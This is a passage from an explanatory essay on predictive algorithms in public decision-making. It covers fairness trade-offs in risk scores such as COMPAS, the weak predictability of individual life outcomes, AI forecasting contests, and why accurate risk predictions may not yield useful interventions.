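If the group has N members, then pN of them reoffend, and the score flags pN × (1 − FNR) of these. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false-positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves

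FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In group A, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of its flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 40%. In group B, 300 people reoffend and the score flags 180 of them. It also flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, a person who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A.

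An agency that wants to close this gap has to give up something else.

| What the agency keeps equal | FPR (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 40% / 17% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| PPV and FPR | 17% / 17% | 74% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| FPR and FNR | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 39% |

Ignoring about 286 of group A's 500 flags at random would produce the second row. This would leave unflagged 114 people who would not have reoffended and 171 who would. Producing the third row would mean wrongly flagging 160 more people in group B without catching any more reoffenders. There are less wasteful ways to equalise error rates, such as setting a different cutoff for each group, but then two people with the same estimated risk can get different treatment because they belong to different groups.

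Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the New York bail study, proved a related theorem with Manish Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. As *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the result, a score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups unless the groups have the same overall rate of reoffending or the score predicts perfectly.

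These results explain the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were more likely than their White counterparts to have had a high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that Black and White defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms both observations and suggests that the two sides may simply have looked at the score from different perspectives. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended is more likely to care about the chance of being locked up by mistake. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups, Northpointe could have equalised the false-positive rates without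 changing what a high score meant only by missing a larger share of the Black defendants who would be re-arrested.

The arithmetic does not show that COMPAS was fair, however, because the disputed base rates measured re-arrest rather than crime. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, policing causes some of the difference between the base rates, and a score that predicts arrests equally reliably across racial groups may not do the same for crime. The health algorithm had the same problem because it was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

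Better prediction could in principle resolve the conflict between the fairness criteria, because a perfect score has no errors to distribute and a more accurate one has fewer. The gap between goal and target is harder to close, because a perfect forecast of medical spending would still have passed over sick patients on whom little money was spent.

Equal base rates would also remove the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who choose their behavior partly in response to how a system will classify them, so base rates can change. In theory, a system could then bring the groups' base rates together, but in the model this still involves trade-offs about how to treat people. Wang and colleagues prefer to work on the causes directly, for instance by helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted absence. This could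 narrow the differences between groups, but probably slowly, and the court must make its decisions in the meantime.

### Officials face the same arithmetic

The theorem applies to human judges as well as scores, so a score's inability to meet every reasonable standard of fairness is not a reason to keep public decisions in officials' hands. The identity behind the theorem depends only on how many people fall into each category, regardless of who sorted them. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others also has a false-positive rate, a false-negative rate and a positive predictive value for each group. If the base rates differ and the judge makes mistakes, the three can't all be equal across groups. The main difference is that nobody can calculate the judge's rates directly, because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released.

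Officials also need targets. A call screener who has never seen a risk score still has some idea of what counts as danger to a child, and may rely too heavily on how alarming the caller sounds. Outsiders can at least test and dispute a written target. Obermeyer and colleagues could swap one target for another and count how many Black patients each would admit, which they could not have done with the private judgement of a few hundred doctors. Critics of Allegheny's first version could object to repeated reports as a measure of harm because the county had published that target.

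Wang and colleagues, who make a much wider case against predictive systems, accept that formal scores can expose discrimination. But they object that a system applies one definition of fairness to everyone, whereas people who decide cases can go on discussing bias and values as they work. This is a loss where such discussion takes place, but it is less clear that it usually does. The magistrates in Harris County, for example, don't seem to have reached any shared policy.

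A stronger objection is that the choice is often open to debate only in theory. Most developers who claim that their tools are fair don't say what they mean by it, according to Wang and colleagues, and companies usually keep their models secret. In Allegheny, researchers cited by *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* concluded that the developers' design decisions were in effect policy choices made without democratic oversight. Choosing the inputs can be such a decision. Liu and colleagues discuss the tool's use of disability information, which reportedly drew legal scrutiny. Whether a parent's disability should count towards an investigation is not only a question of accuracy, even if the developers could defend its use on that ground.

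### Who has to choose

Statistical expertise helps with these choices but doesn't settle them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly suggests matching the criterion to the decision. If a flag only triggers a second look, equal false-negative rates may matter most, so that the screening doesn't overlook one group's cases more often than another's. If a flag can put someone in jail, there is a stronger case for equal false-positive rates. A doctor who applies a single cutoff to all patients needs a calibrated score. But a victims' group and a defence lawyer could disagree over the advice about jail, since equal false-positive rates might mean releasing more people who go on to offend.

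Small technical decisions can also have political consequences, such as whether to measure the gap between two groups as a difference or a ratio. If their false-positive rates are 40% and 17%, the difference is 23 percentage points and the ratio is about 2.3. If a better score cut the rates to 4% and 1.7%, the difference would shrink to 2.3 points but the ratio would stay the same. An official could then report great progress towards equality using the difference, or none using the ratio. Adding more criteria doesn't remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair, because some difference between the groups can always go unmeasured.

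If nobody with public authority chooses the target and the fairness criterion, somebody else does by default. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Anne Washington, who writes that there is no single mathematical definition of fairness and that the people who control the algorithms define it. In the COMPAS case, a private company controlled the algorithm, which helped courts decide whom to jail. A legislature could instead name the target and the criterion in law, or an agency could set them after hearing from those affected. Either could publish figures like those in the two tables above before deciding. Combining the preferences of citizens who disagree is a separate difficulty. But a defendant who objects to a 40% false-positive rate should at least be able to find out who accepted it and on what authority.

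## How far lives and public events can be predicted

Even if a public body chooses its target openly and everyone agrees to it, nobody may be able to predict it well. Sociologists have spent years measuring how accurately anyone can forecast the course of an ordinary life, with mostly discouraging results. AI systems now match some of the best human forecasters of public events, so the poor results for individual lives need explaining.

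### The Fragile Families Challenge

Much of the evidence comes from a long-running American survey, now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study. Its researchers have followed children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, deliberately including many whose parents were unmarried. They collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, mostly from parents but sometimes from teachers, child care providers and the children.

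In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues turned this survey into a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, and published the results in 2020. Entrants used data on 4,242 families up to the child's ninth year to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship at home and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job. The organisers scored the entries on answers that were not yet public. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that entrants submitted 160 models and could use 12,942 facts about each family. The best R² was 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss.

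With an R² of 0.23, the typical error was still about 88% as large as the error from guessing the average for everyone, because R² compares squared errors and the square root of 1 − 0.23 is about 0.88. The winning models also did only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

### 484 outcomes at age 15

Six outcomes are too few to show whether other parts of these teenagers' lives were easier to predict. A team that included Salganik therefore went back to the survey and tried to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). These ranged from honours courses and drug dealing to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They again used only data collected up to age nine. After hundreds of hours of cleaning, they had over 15,000 features, meaning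 recorded facts such as the answer to one survey question. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models by combining two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of choosing up to 50 features, and 17 kinds of model with various settings.

With so many models, some will do well on any particular set of families by luck, so the researchers divided the families into five parts. They used four parts to train the models and pick a winner, then scored only the winner on the fifth. They repeated this with each of the other parts set aside in turn.

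The median R² was 0.03, which means typical errors were only about 1.5% smaller than those from guessing the average. For 31% of outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. Compared with a model that used only the feature most closely associated with the outcome, the winning model had a median gain in R² of 0.01 across all outcomes and only 0.06 among the best-predicted tenth.

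Some outcomes were much easier to predict than the rest, including a few that matter to public agencies.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of the winning model | R² with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Parents married to each other | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver had ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Child had public health insurance | 0.43 | 0.35 |
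| Household received food stamps | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Most of these outcomes change slowly. For household income, a single feature, presumably an earlier report of income, did as well as the winning model. Whether an adult has ever smoked regularly depends mostly on the past. For height, a model with two features, the child's sex and how tall the child was for a nine-year-old, matched the complex models with an R² of 0.62. Sex was the best single feature, but alone it gave an R² of only 0.33.

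Predictions of outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. This may be because adults' lives are more settled, though the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations.

An agency might do better than these figures suggest. Cantrell and colleagues used ready-made methods and did not test newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many prediction problems that use tables of data. They worked with only 2,121 families because they kept half the sample for a final check, whereas a government may have records on millions of people. They also predicted outcomes six years ahead, while social services often want to know about the next few weeks or months. But an agency's task is harder in other ways. Few agencies have as much information about a family as this survey collected, and an agency has to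 apply its model to later years, when the old patterns may no longer hold. The German model of unemployment spells used records on about 274,000 people and predicted a much nearer outcome, but its R² was still only 0.15.

### Who will have a child

A Dutch contest tested whether much larger datasets or more advanced models would improve predictions. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues describe how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. In one part of the contest, they used a survey that included 1,382 people with known outcomes. In the other, some of them used government registers covering the taxes, jobs, benefits, housing and families of about six million people.

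The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. For the best survey model, these figures were 66% and 91%. The organisers combined each pair of figures into an F1 score (twice their product divided by their sum), where 1 means perfect prediction. The register model scored 0.59 and the survey model 0.76. Births were more common among the survey's respondents, which raised the survey model's score. After the researchers adjusted for this, it scored 0.63, so the far larger registers still gave no advantage.

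The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64 before the adjustment, and most of the submitted survey models did not beat it. No tax record contains the answer, although a combination of other facts might have given some indication of it.

Two register teams used methods related to modern AI. One trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on people's life histories, and the other gave a language model life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly behind an established method that combines decision trees. The contest ended in October 2024, so its results are not direct evidence about later models. But the five leading register models, though they differed, all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, which suggests that the records lacked some relevant information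 about those people.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from biological chance. They simulated a population in which trying to conceive depended only on age, having a partner and wanting a child. They set at random how quickly each couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whose contraception failed. A model given accurate data on all three characteristics still scored only between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains part of the gap between the contest's best scores and a perfect 1. The rest must come from missing facts, imperfect methods, or chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

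### Where the errors come from

The Brier score formula from the comparison of formulas with experts, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², also helps separate the causes of error. The forecast p will be a poor estimate of the group's true rate q if there are too few past cases or the type of model is unsuitable. More cases and better models can shrink (p − q)² almost to nothing, but they can't reduce q(1 − q).

New facts can reduce this error. Suppose 30 of 100 people with identical records will still be out of work in a year, so the error, q(1 − q), is 0.21. The office adds a question that divides them into two groups of 50. In one group, 25 people will stay unemployed, and in the other, five will. The error is now 0.25 in the first group and 0.09 in the second, which averages 0.17. Compared with guessing 0.3 for everyone, this is an R² of about 0.19, the same as the best forecast of school grades in the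 Fragile Families Challenge. A question that separated people with a 50% risk from people with a 10% risk would be useful to an office, but most of the variation would remain unexplained.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the American survey to find out which facts it had missed, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had got badly wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe one girl who did better than predicted because she had strong support, unrecorded by the survey, from people outside her immediate family. An agency could ask about such things, but people may not want to answer. A woman might tell an anonymous survey that she plans to have a baby but reasonably refuse to tell an employment office. Others might answer less truthfully if a benefit depended on what they said.

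The interviews also revealed facts that the survey had recorded wrongly or too coarsely. More careful records would help, and so would combining answers to several questions, because random errors in individual answers partly cancel out in the total. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for outcomes that combined several answers, such as a hardship score based on hunger, eviction and trouble paying bills, compared with 0.02 for the others.

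More cases improve predictions up to a point. When Sivak and colleagues cut the register data down to the size of the survey, the best model's score fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Nearly all of the improvement from more data came within the first 100,000 people, and adding millions more helped little. The American survey is far smaller than that, so including more families would probably improve its forecasts somewhat.

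No new model or larger dataset can include events that have not happened yet. If a parent falls ill when a child is 13, data recorded when the child was nine will show at most a slightly raised risk. An agency can forecast over a shorter period, or revise its forecast as things change, as the Estonian employment service does. But a call screener who has to decide today whether to investigate a family can't wait for more information. It is also hard to tell how much of an outcome is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues point out that some of the variation they attributed to chance may have genetic or environmental causes that researchers could in principle measure.

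So the low scores don't prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that proving this would require ruling out all the other explanations, and they cite outcomes that researchers have predicted much better, such as the hourly wages of people in their forties (an R² of 0.53) and dropping out of education. They argue more narrowly that forecasts from the data typically available are very likely to be weak, especially for young and marginalised people. Child protection and social services deal with many such people.

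### AI and the forecasting of public events

Expert forecasts of public events used to have a poor reputation as well. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the Cold War. Forecasting contests now test such analysts with precise questions. Entrants give a probability for each possible answer, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known.

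AI systems have improved very quickly at forecasting public events. In September 2026, an AI won the forecasting website Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close. He works with a company that builds such systems, but the contest results support his claim.

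*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots were 20.03 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. The summer gap could easily be luck, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at 12.08 points behind the professionals, so a ministry that bought a bot without checking its record might get much worse forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

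### Why individual lives are a different problem

These contests compare AI systems with people, so a system can match the best human forecasters while both are often wrong. R² instead compares a model's forecasts with perfect ones and with always guessing the average. If the Fragile Families Challenge had ranked its models against social workers, the models might well have won, as formulas usually did in the studies Meehl collected, but their forecasts would have been just as weak.

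The questions are also easier in some respects. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, all due to be settled between January and May, while the survey researchers had to look six years ahead. News about a public event keeps arriving, and a forecaster can look up polls, prices or official statements, but nobody publishes news about whether a particular teenager's grades are slipping. A language model trained on a great deal of history can also draw on similar past events.

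Many public events also depend on the combined actions of many people, whose individual luck tends to average out. Suppose 10,000 jobseekers each have a 15% chance of staying unemployed for more than a year, and one person's luck has no effect on another's. About 1,500 of them will stay unemployed that long, and the total will fall between roughly 1,430 and 1,570 about 95% of the time. An office could plan its budget around that total without knowing who those people will be.

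Past rates become a poor guide when something affects everyone at once, as the pandemic did. A Catalan office that expected the 2019 rate of long-term unemployment to continue in 2020 would have planned for 2,440 long spells out of 10,000 and faced 3,280. Forecasting such a shock takes knowledge beyond the office's own files, so a good forecaster of public events could help.

### What event forecasts offer a government

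The most obvious use of AI forecasting is in planning. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. With a capable AI system, even a small employment service could get a weekly estimate of how likely unemployment is to pass some level by the summer. It could then recruit counsellors early if the risk rose, although the forecast would not identify the jobseekers who needed them.

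Ministers more often want to know what will happen if they do something. Alexander calls these conditional forecasts, and lists them first among the abilities that researchers still have to test. The contests on ordinary questions don't show whether systems can make them reliably, partly because conditional forecasts are much harder to score. Suppose a system forecasts that long-term unemployment will be 12% if the government doubles its training budget and 15% if it doesn't. If the government doubles the budget, officials can check the first number but never the second, even though the difference between them was the reason for spending the money. Even if both forecasts were reliable, doubling the budget could be a poor decision, since the money might do more good elsewhere. A system can build up a record on forecasts whose conditions come true, but a record on elections and prices is only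 indirect evidence that its advice about a training budget is good.

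## From an accurate prediction to a useful decision

Schools, hospitals and employment offices predict who is at risk because they hope to reduce that risk. An accurate prediction is not enough, since the people at highest risk are not always the ones these institutions can help.

### Risk and treatment effect

An office also needs to know the treatment effect, the difference its help would make to each person. Suppose a school has mentors for 100 students and knows how four groups of 100 would fare with and without a mentor.

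| Group of 100 students | Dropouts without mentors | Dropouts with mentors | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to move to another city | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Failing several courses | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Often absent | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Doing well | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The school prevents two dropouts if it gives its mentors to the 100 students with the highest risk, and 20 if it gives them to the students who are failing courses. A better risk score would not help, because the risks in the second column are already exactly right. The students in the first row come from an example in *Against Predictive Optimization*, where Wang and colleagues point out that someone who is leaving town may have a high risk of dropping out but gain little from a programme to prevent it.

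Treatment effects are harder to learn than risks. School records show how each student did either with a mentor or without one, never both. A model fitted to ordinary records also picks up the effects of any help people were already getting. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated patients with asthma as unlikely to need readmission to hospital. These patients did well because doctors often sent them to intensive care. If a hospital had given them less care because of their low risk scores, it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

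In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example was deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, and everybody knows what an umbrella does, so a rain forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a single such policy problem. Detention before trial comes fairly close for one outcome, missed hearings. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so detaining the people most likely to be absent prevents the most absences. Mentoring and job training are different because they work for some people and not for others.

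An agency can instead build a model that directly estimates how much its help would change people's outcomes. To fit such a model well, the agency usually needs to run an experiment that gives the help to some people at random. In one large pilot, though, caseworkers mostly ignored the suggestions of a model of this kind.

### Two attempts to keep students in education

Since 2012 Wisconsin has run a Dropout Early Warning System for its public schools. It uses over 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labels the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk pupils first but lets the schools decide what to do.

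Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils to see whether the warnings were accurate and whether they helped. The warnings sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group.

To test whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the fixed cutoff between the moderate and high-risk labels. These pupils are almost identical, so if those with the high-risk label graduate more often, the label is the likely reason. Among 1,888 pupils very close to the cutoff, the label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly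 negative. The comparison also measures only the difference between the two labels, so it would miss any benefit that both groups got from their school's use of the system.

One explanation is that schools had too little guidance or money to act on the warnings. Earlier trials had similar results. One of them covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, the warning system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions and low grades.

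*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) describes a trial at 11 American public universities that paid for help as well as warnings. The trial included over 10,000 students, all from poorer families or the first in their family to attend college, and randomly assigned some to get only their university's ordinary advising. The rest also got a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who helped them plan their degree and received alerts when a student went off course.

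Across all 11 universities, the graduation rate was 70% both for students with the extra advising and for those without it, so the programme as a whole had no detectable effect. Liu and colleagues contrast the weak results from Wisconsin with the success at one of these universities, Georgia State, where 68% of the students with the extra advising graduated within six years, compared with 61% of the others.

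Rossman and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. The other ten universities stopped after three years, while Georgia State continued for six. Some of the ten had no working alert system for the first half of their three years. At eight of them, students kept a main adviser in their own department and were often unsure what the second adviser was for. These explanations are plausible, but luck could also explain the difference. If the programme had made no difference anywhere, there would still have been about an 18% chance of a result as statistically strong as Georgia State's at one or more of the 11 universities. However, there was some reason to expect a better result at Georgia State, because it led the trial and the programme was partly modelled on its earlier reforms.

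The gain at Georgia State was also much larger for Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%, than for other students, whose rate rose from 68% to 69%. The alerts did not use race, but Black students had somewhat more contact with their advisers, an average of 23.3 interactions over four years compared with 21.2. The trial cannot show how much the predictions contributed, because it tested them together with lighter caseloads and degree planning. An adviser with only 150 students might have done nearly as well without the alerts.

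### More accuracy or more staff

An agency with money to spare could buy better predictions or hire more people to act on the ones it has. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, one of whom was also lead author on the Wisconsin study, built a mathematical model of this choice.

In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off members of a population, who make up a share β of it. It has the staff to check only a share α. It predicts how well off each person is and checks those with the lowest predictions. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off people whom it checks. If people's actual welfare and the errors in the predictions both follow bell curves, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, V depends only on α, β and R²:

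V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β, where ρ = √R²

Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share α of the population below it. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve quantities with correlation ρ, here predicted and actual welfare, both fall below their cutoffs. The numerator is therefore the share of the population who are among the worst-off and get a check. Dividing it by β gives the share of the worst-off who get one.

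The researchers illustrate the model with an agency that is looking for the worst-off fifth. In a population of 1,000, that means 200 people.

| Agency's situation | People checked | Worst-off people found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of 0.25, staff to check 20% | 200 | 87 | 44% |
| Better model: R² of 0.45 | 200 | 109 | 54% |
| More staff: enough to check 40% | 400 | 138 | 69% |

Checking 200 people at random would find about 40 of the worst-off, so even the weaker model more than doubles the number found. From there, doubling the staff adds about 25 percentage points and the better model adds about 11. The gain from doubling the staff is roughly 2.4 times as large, so the agency should hire staff unless that would cost more than 2.4 times as much as the better model.

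The two improvements are equal only in that each adds 0.2 to a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of checks is expensive, but agencies know how to do it. Raising R² from 0.25 to 0.45 may be impossible however much an agency spends, since no entry in the Fragile Families Challenge exceeded 0.23 for any outcome.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also prove a more general result for worst-off groups of between 3% and 50% of the population. If R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, and the agency can check no more people than the group contains, a small increase in capacity finds at least as many of the group's members as an equally small increase in R². Better prediction is most valuable when the agency is more or less guessing, and when the model is nearly perfect and there is just enough staff to check everyone in the group.

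Their German data on jobseekers do not follow bell curves, but the results were similar. With an R² of 0.15, an office that wanted to reach 75% of the people at high risk had to see as many jobseekers as there were people at high risk, plus about another 25% of all jobseekers. This held for every cutoff the researchers used for high risk. To reach 75% of the people who would be out of work for over a year, who were 15% of jobseekers, the office had to see about 40% of everyone who registered. The researchers also tried a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper. It reduced the share of high-risk people found by only 1–8%, depending on capacity, and an office could make up the loss by seeing a few more people.

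In the model, checking somebody who turns out to be fine does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an interview at an employment office, but not for a child protection investigation. The model also counts finding a worst-off person as a success, whether or not the agency can help them.

In Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could prevent at least as many dropouts as it would with individual scores if it chose pupils using only facts about their school and district, such as size and budget. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If a programme helped only pupils with a particular problem, such as trouble with reading, a school would still need to know which pupils had it.

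Waiting for more accurate predictions can also mean acting too late. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency that learns more about people each month but loses the chance to help those who have already been harmed. Suppose ten tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction each month and 90 others each have a 5% chance. After three months the agency may know exactly which tenants are at high risk, but on average only about one of the ten will still have a home. The people who remain are also more alike and so harder to rank. In this model, the case for acting early on rough predictions is strongest when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

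### Old data in new places

A model fitted in one place may do badly in another. In 2017 Epic, a large American health software company, released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claimed that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool would score the patient with sepsis higher 76% to 83% of the time. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wang and colleagues report that an outside study in 2021 found a rate of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, and that Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

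According to Liu and colleagues, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. If, for example, 10 of every 100 patients had sepsis, doctors would have received 18 alerts, about three of them correct, and no warning about the other seven patients with sepsis. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore correct alerts too.

Courts face the same difficulty with bail scores. The Public Safety Assessment, the points score that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested, came from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that meant a 10% risk in the original data could mean a 1% risk there. A court that detained everyone with that score would then jail about 99 people who would not commit a violent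 offence for each one who would, compared with nine at a 10% risk. Another tool, the Ohio Risk Assessment System, came from a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and courts across the country now use it.

A court can correct the percentages using its own records, but a small county may have too few violent offences to do this reliably. The errors matter less if an agency only needs to rank people. Wisconsin's scores understated pupils' chances of graduating, but pupils with higher scores graduated more often. However, the errors differed between groups. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils had scores close to 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have put White pupils ahead of others who needed help just as much.

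### When predictions change the outcome

Wisconsin intended its warnings to bring high-risk pupils extra help, and so make them less likely to drop out. This makes such a system hard to evaluate. If a school kept every flagged pupil from dropping out, the warnings would all look like false alarms, and a new model fitted to those records would rate similar pupils as low-risk, much as the hospital model did with asthma patients. An agency that keeps retraining its model therefore has to record who received help as well as each person's outcome.

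Acting on a prediction can also help make it true. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which higher bail made defendants more likely to reoffend, so a court that sets high bail because it expects reoffending may cause some of it. Similarly, a lender that charges a borrower more because of a high risk score makes the loan harder to repay.

A model that relies on police data can repeat past patrol decisions, because officers record more offences in the places they patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons 60 patrols cover the first and 40 cover the second. If each patrol records one offence a week, the records will show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 and 40 again the next week, and the new records will seem to confirm its choice. If the model instead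 moves ten patrols each week to the district with more recorded crime, the second district will have none left after four weeks.

Real police forces also hear about crime from victims, which weakens the loop but may not break it. More data of the same kind would not help, since every week repeats the original imbalance. A force could learn more by surveying victims or sending some patrols out at random. The same records also affect predictions about individuals, because someone in a heavily patrolled district is more likely to have the earlier arrests that raise a risk score.

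### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues combine many of these problems into a general argument about "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition excludes software that directs patrols to areas and fixed-rule systems that decide who is eligible for a benefit.

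The researchers searched 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and other sources, and found 47 applications that fitted. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were serious and the tools widespread. Two of the eight are COMPAS and the Allegheny screening tool, and a third is a commercial health algorithm that predicts patients' costs. The others predict job performance, dropping out of school or college, loan repayment, suicide risk and life insurance risk. In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, two of the researchers explain that they also read over 100 papers about the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven criticisms:

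- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may differ from the goal.
- The people the model is used on may differ from those in its data.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, and adjusting the algorithm won't remove the causes.
- People often can't contest a decision effectively, and giving them a real chance to do so would use up much of the money that automation saves.
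- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The researchers argue that a system is legitimate only if it keeps its developer's promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, because the public has put up with these systems on the basis of those promises. They found evidence of all seven flaws in all eight cases, and they argue that the flaws come from the method itself, so a new system will probably have them too. They conclude that people should presume any such system to be illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, and they offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues write that the problems cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

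The strength of the presumption varies with the setting. The researchers see little harm in a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. They ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when the people affected can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity.

Their evidence is thinner than the phrase "all seven flaws in all eight cases" suggests. Of the 56 combinations of case and flaw, they rate 34 as having only partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They reasonably attribute the gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, but the flaws remain unproven in those cases. They also didn't set out to compare failures with successes, so their study can't show how often such systems do more harm than good. A flaw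 also need not be fatal. Changing what a health algorithm predicted removed most of the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues had measured, and the tool still made predictions about individuals.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of automated decisions usually reply that people decide badly too. Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this the "Awful Human Argument" and note that it strongly influences law and policy. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, makes this argument against *AI Snake Oil*, a later book by two of the researchers behind *Against Predictive Optimization*. He writes that people game human interviewers as well as software, and recalls a friend with perfect eyesight who wore glasses to a job interview to look smarter. He also argues that biased software is easier to fix than biased people, and gives the health algorithm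 as an example.

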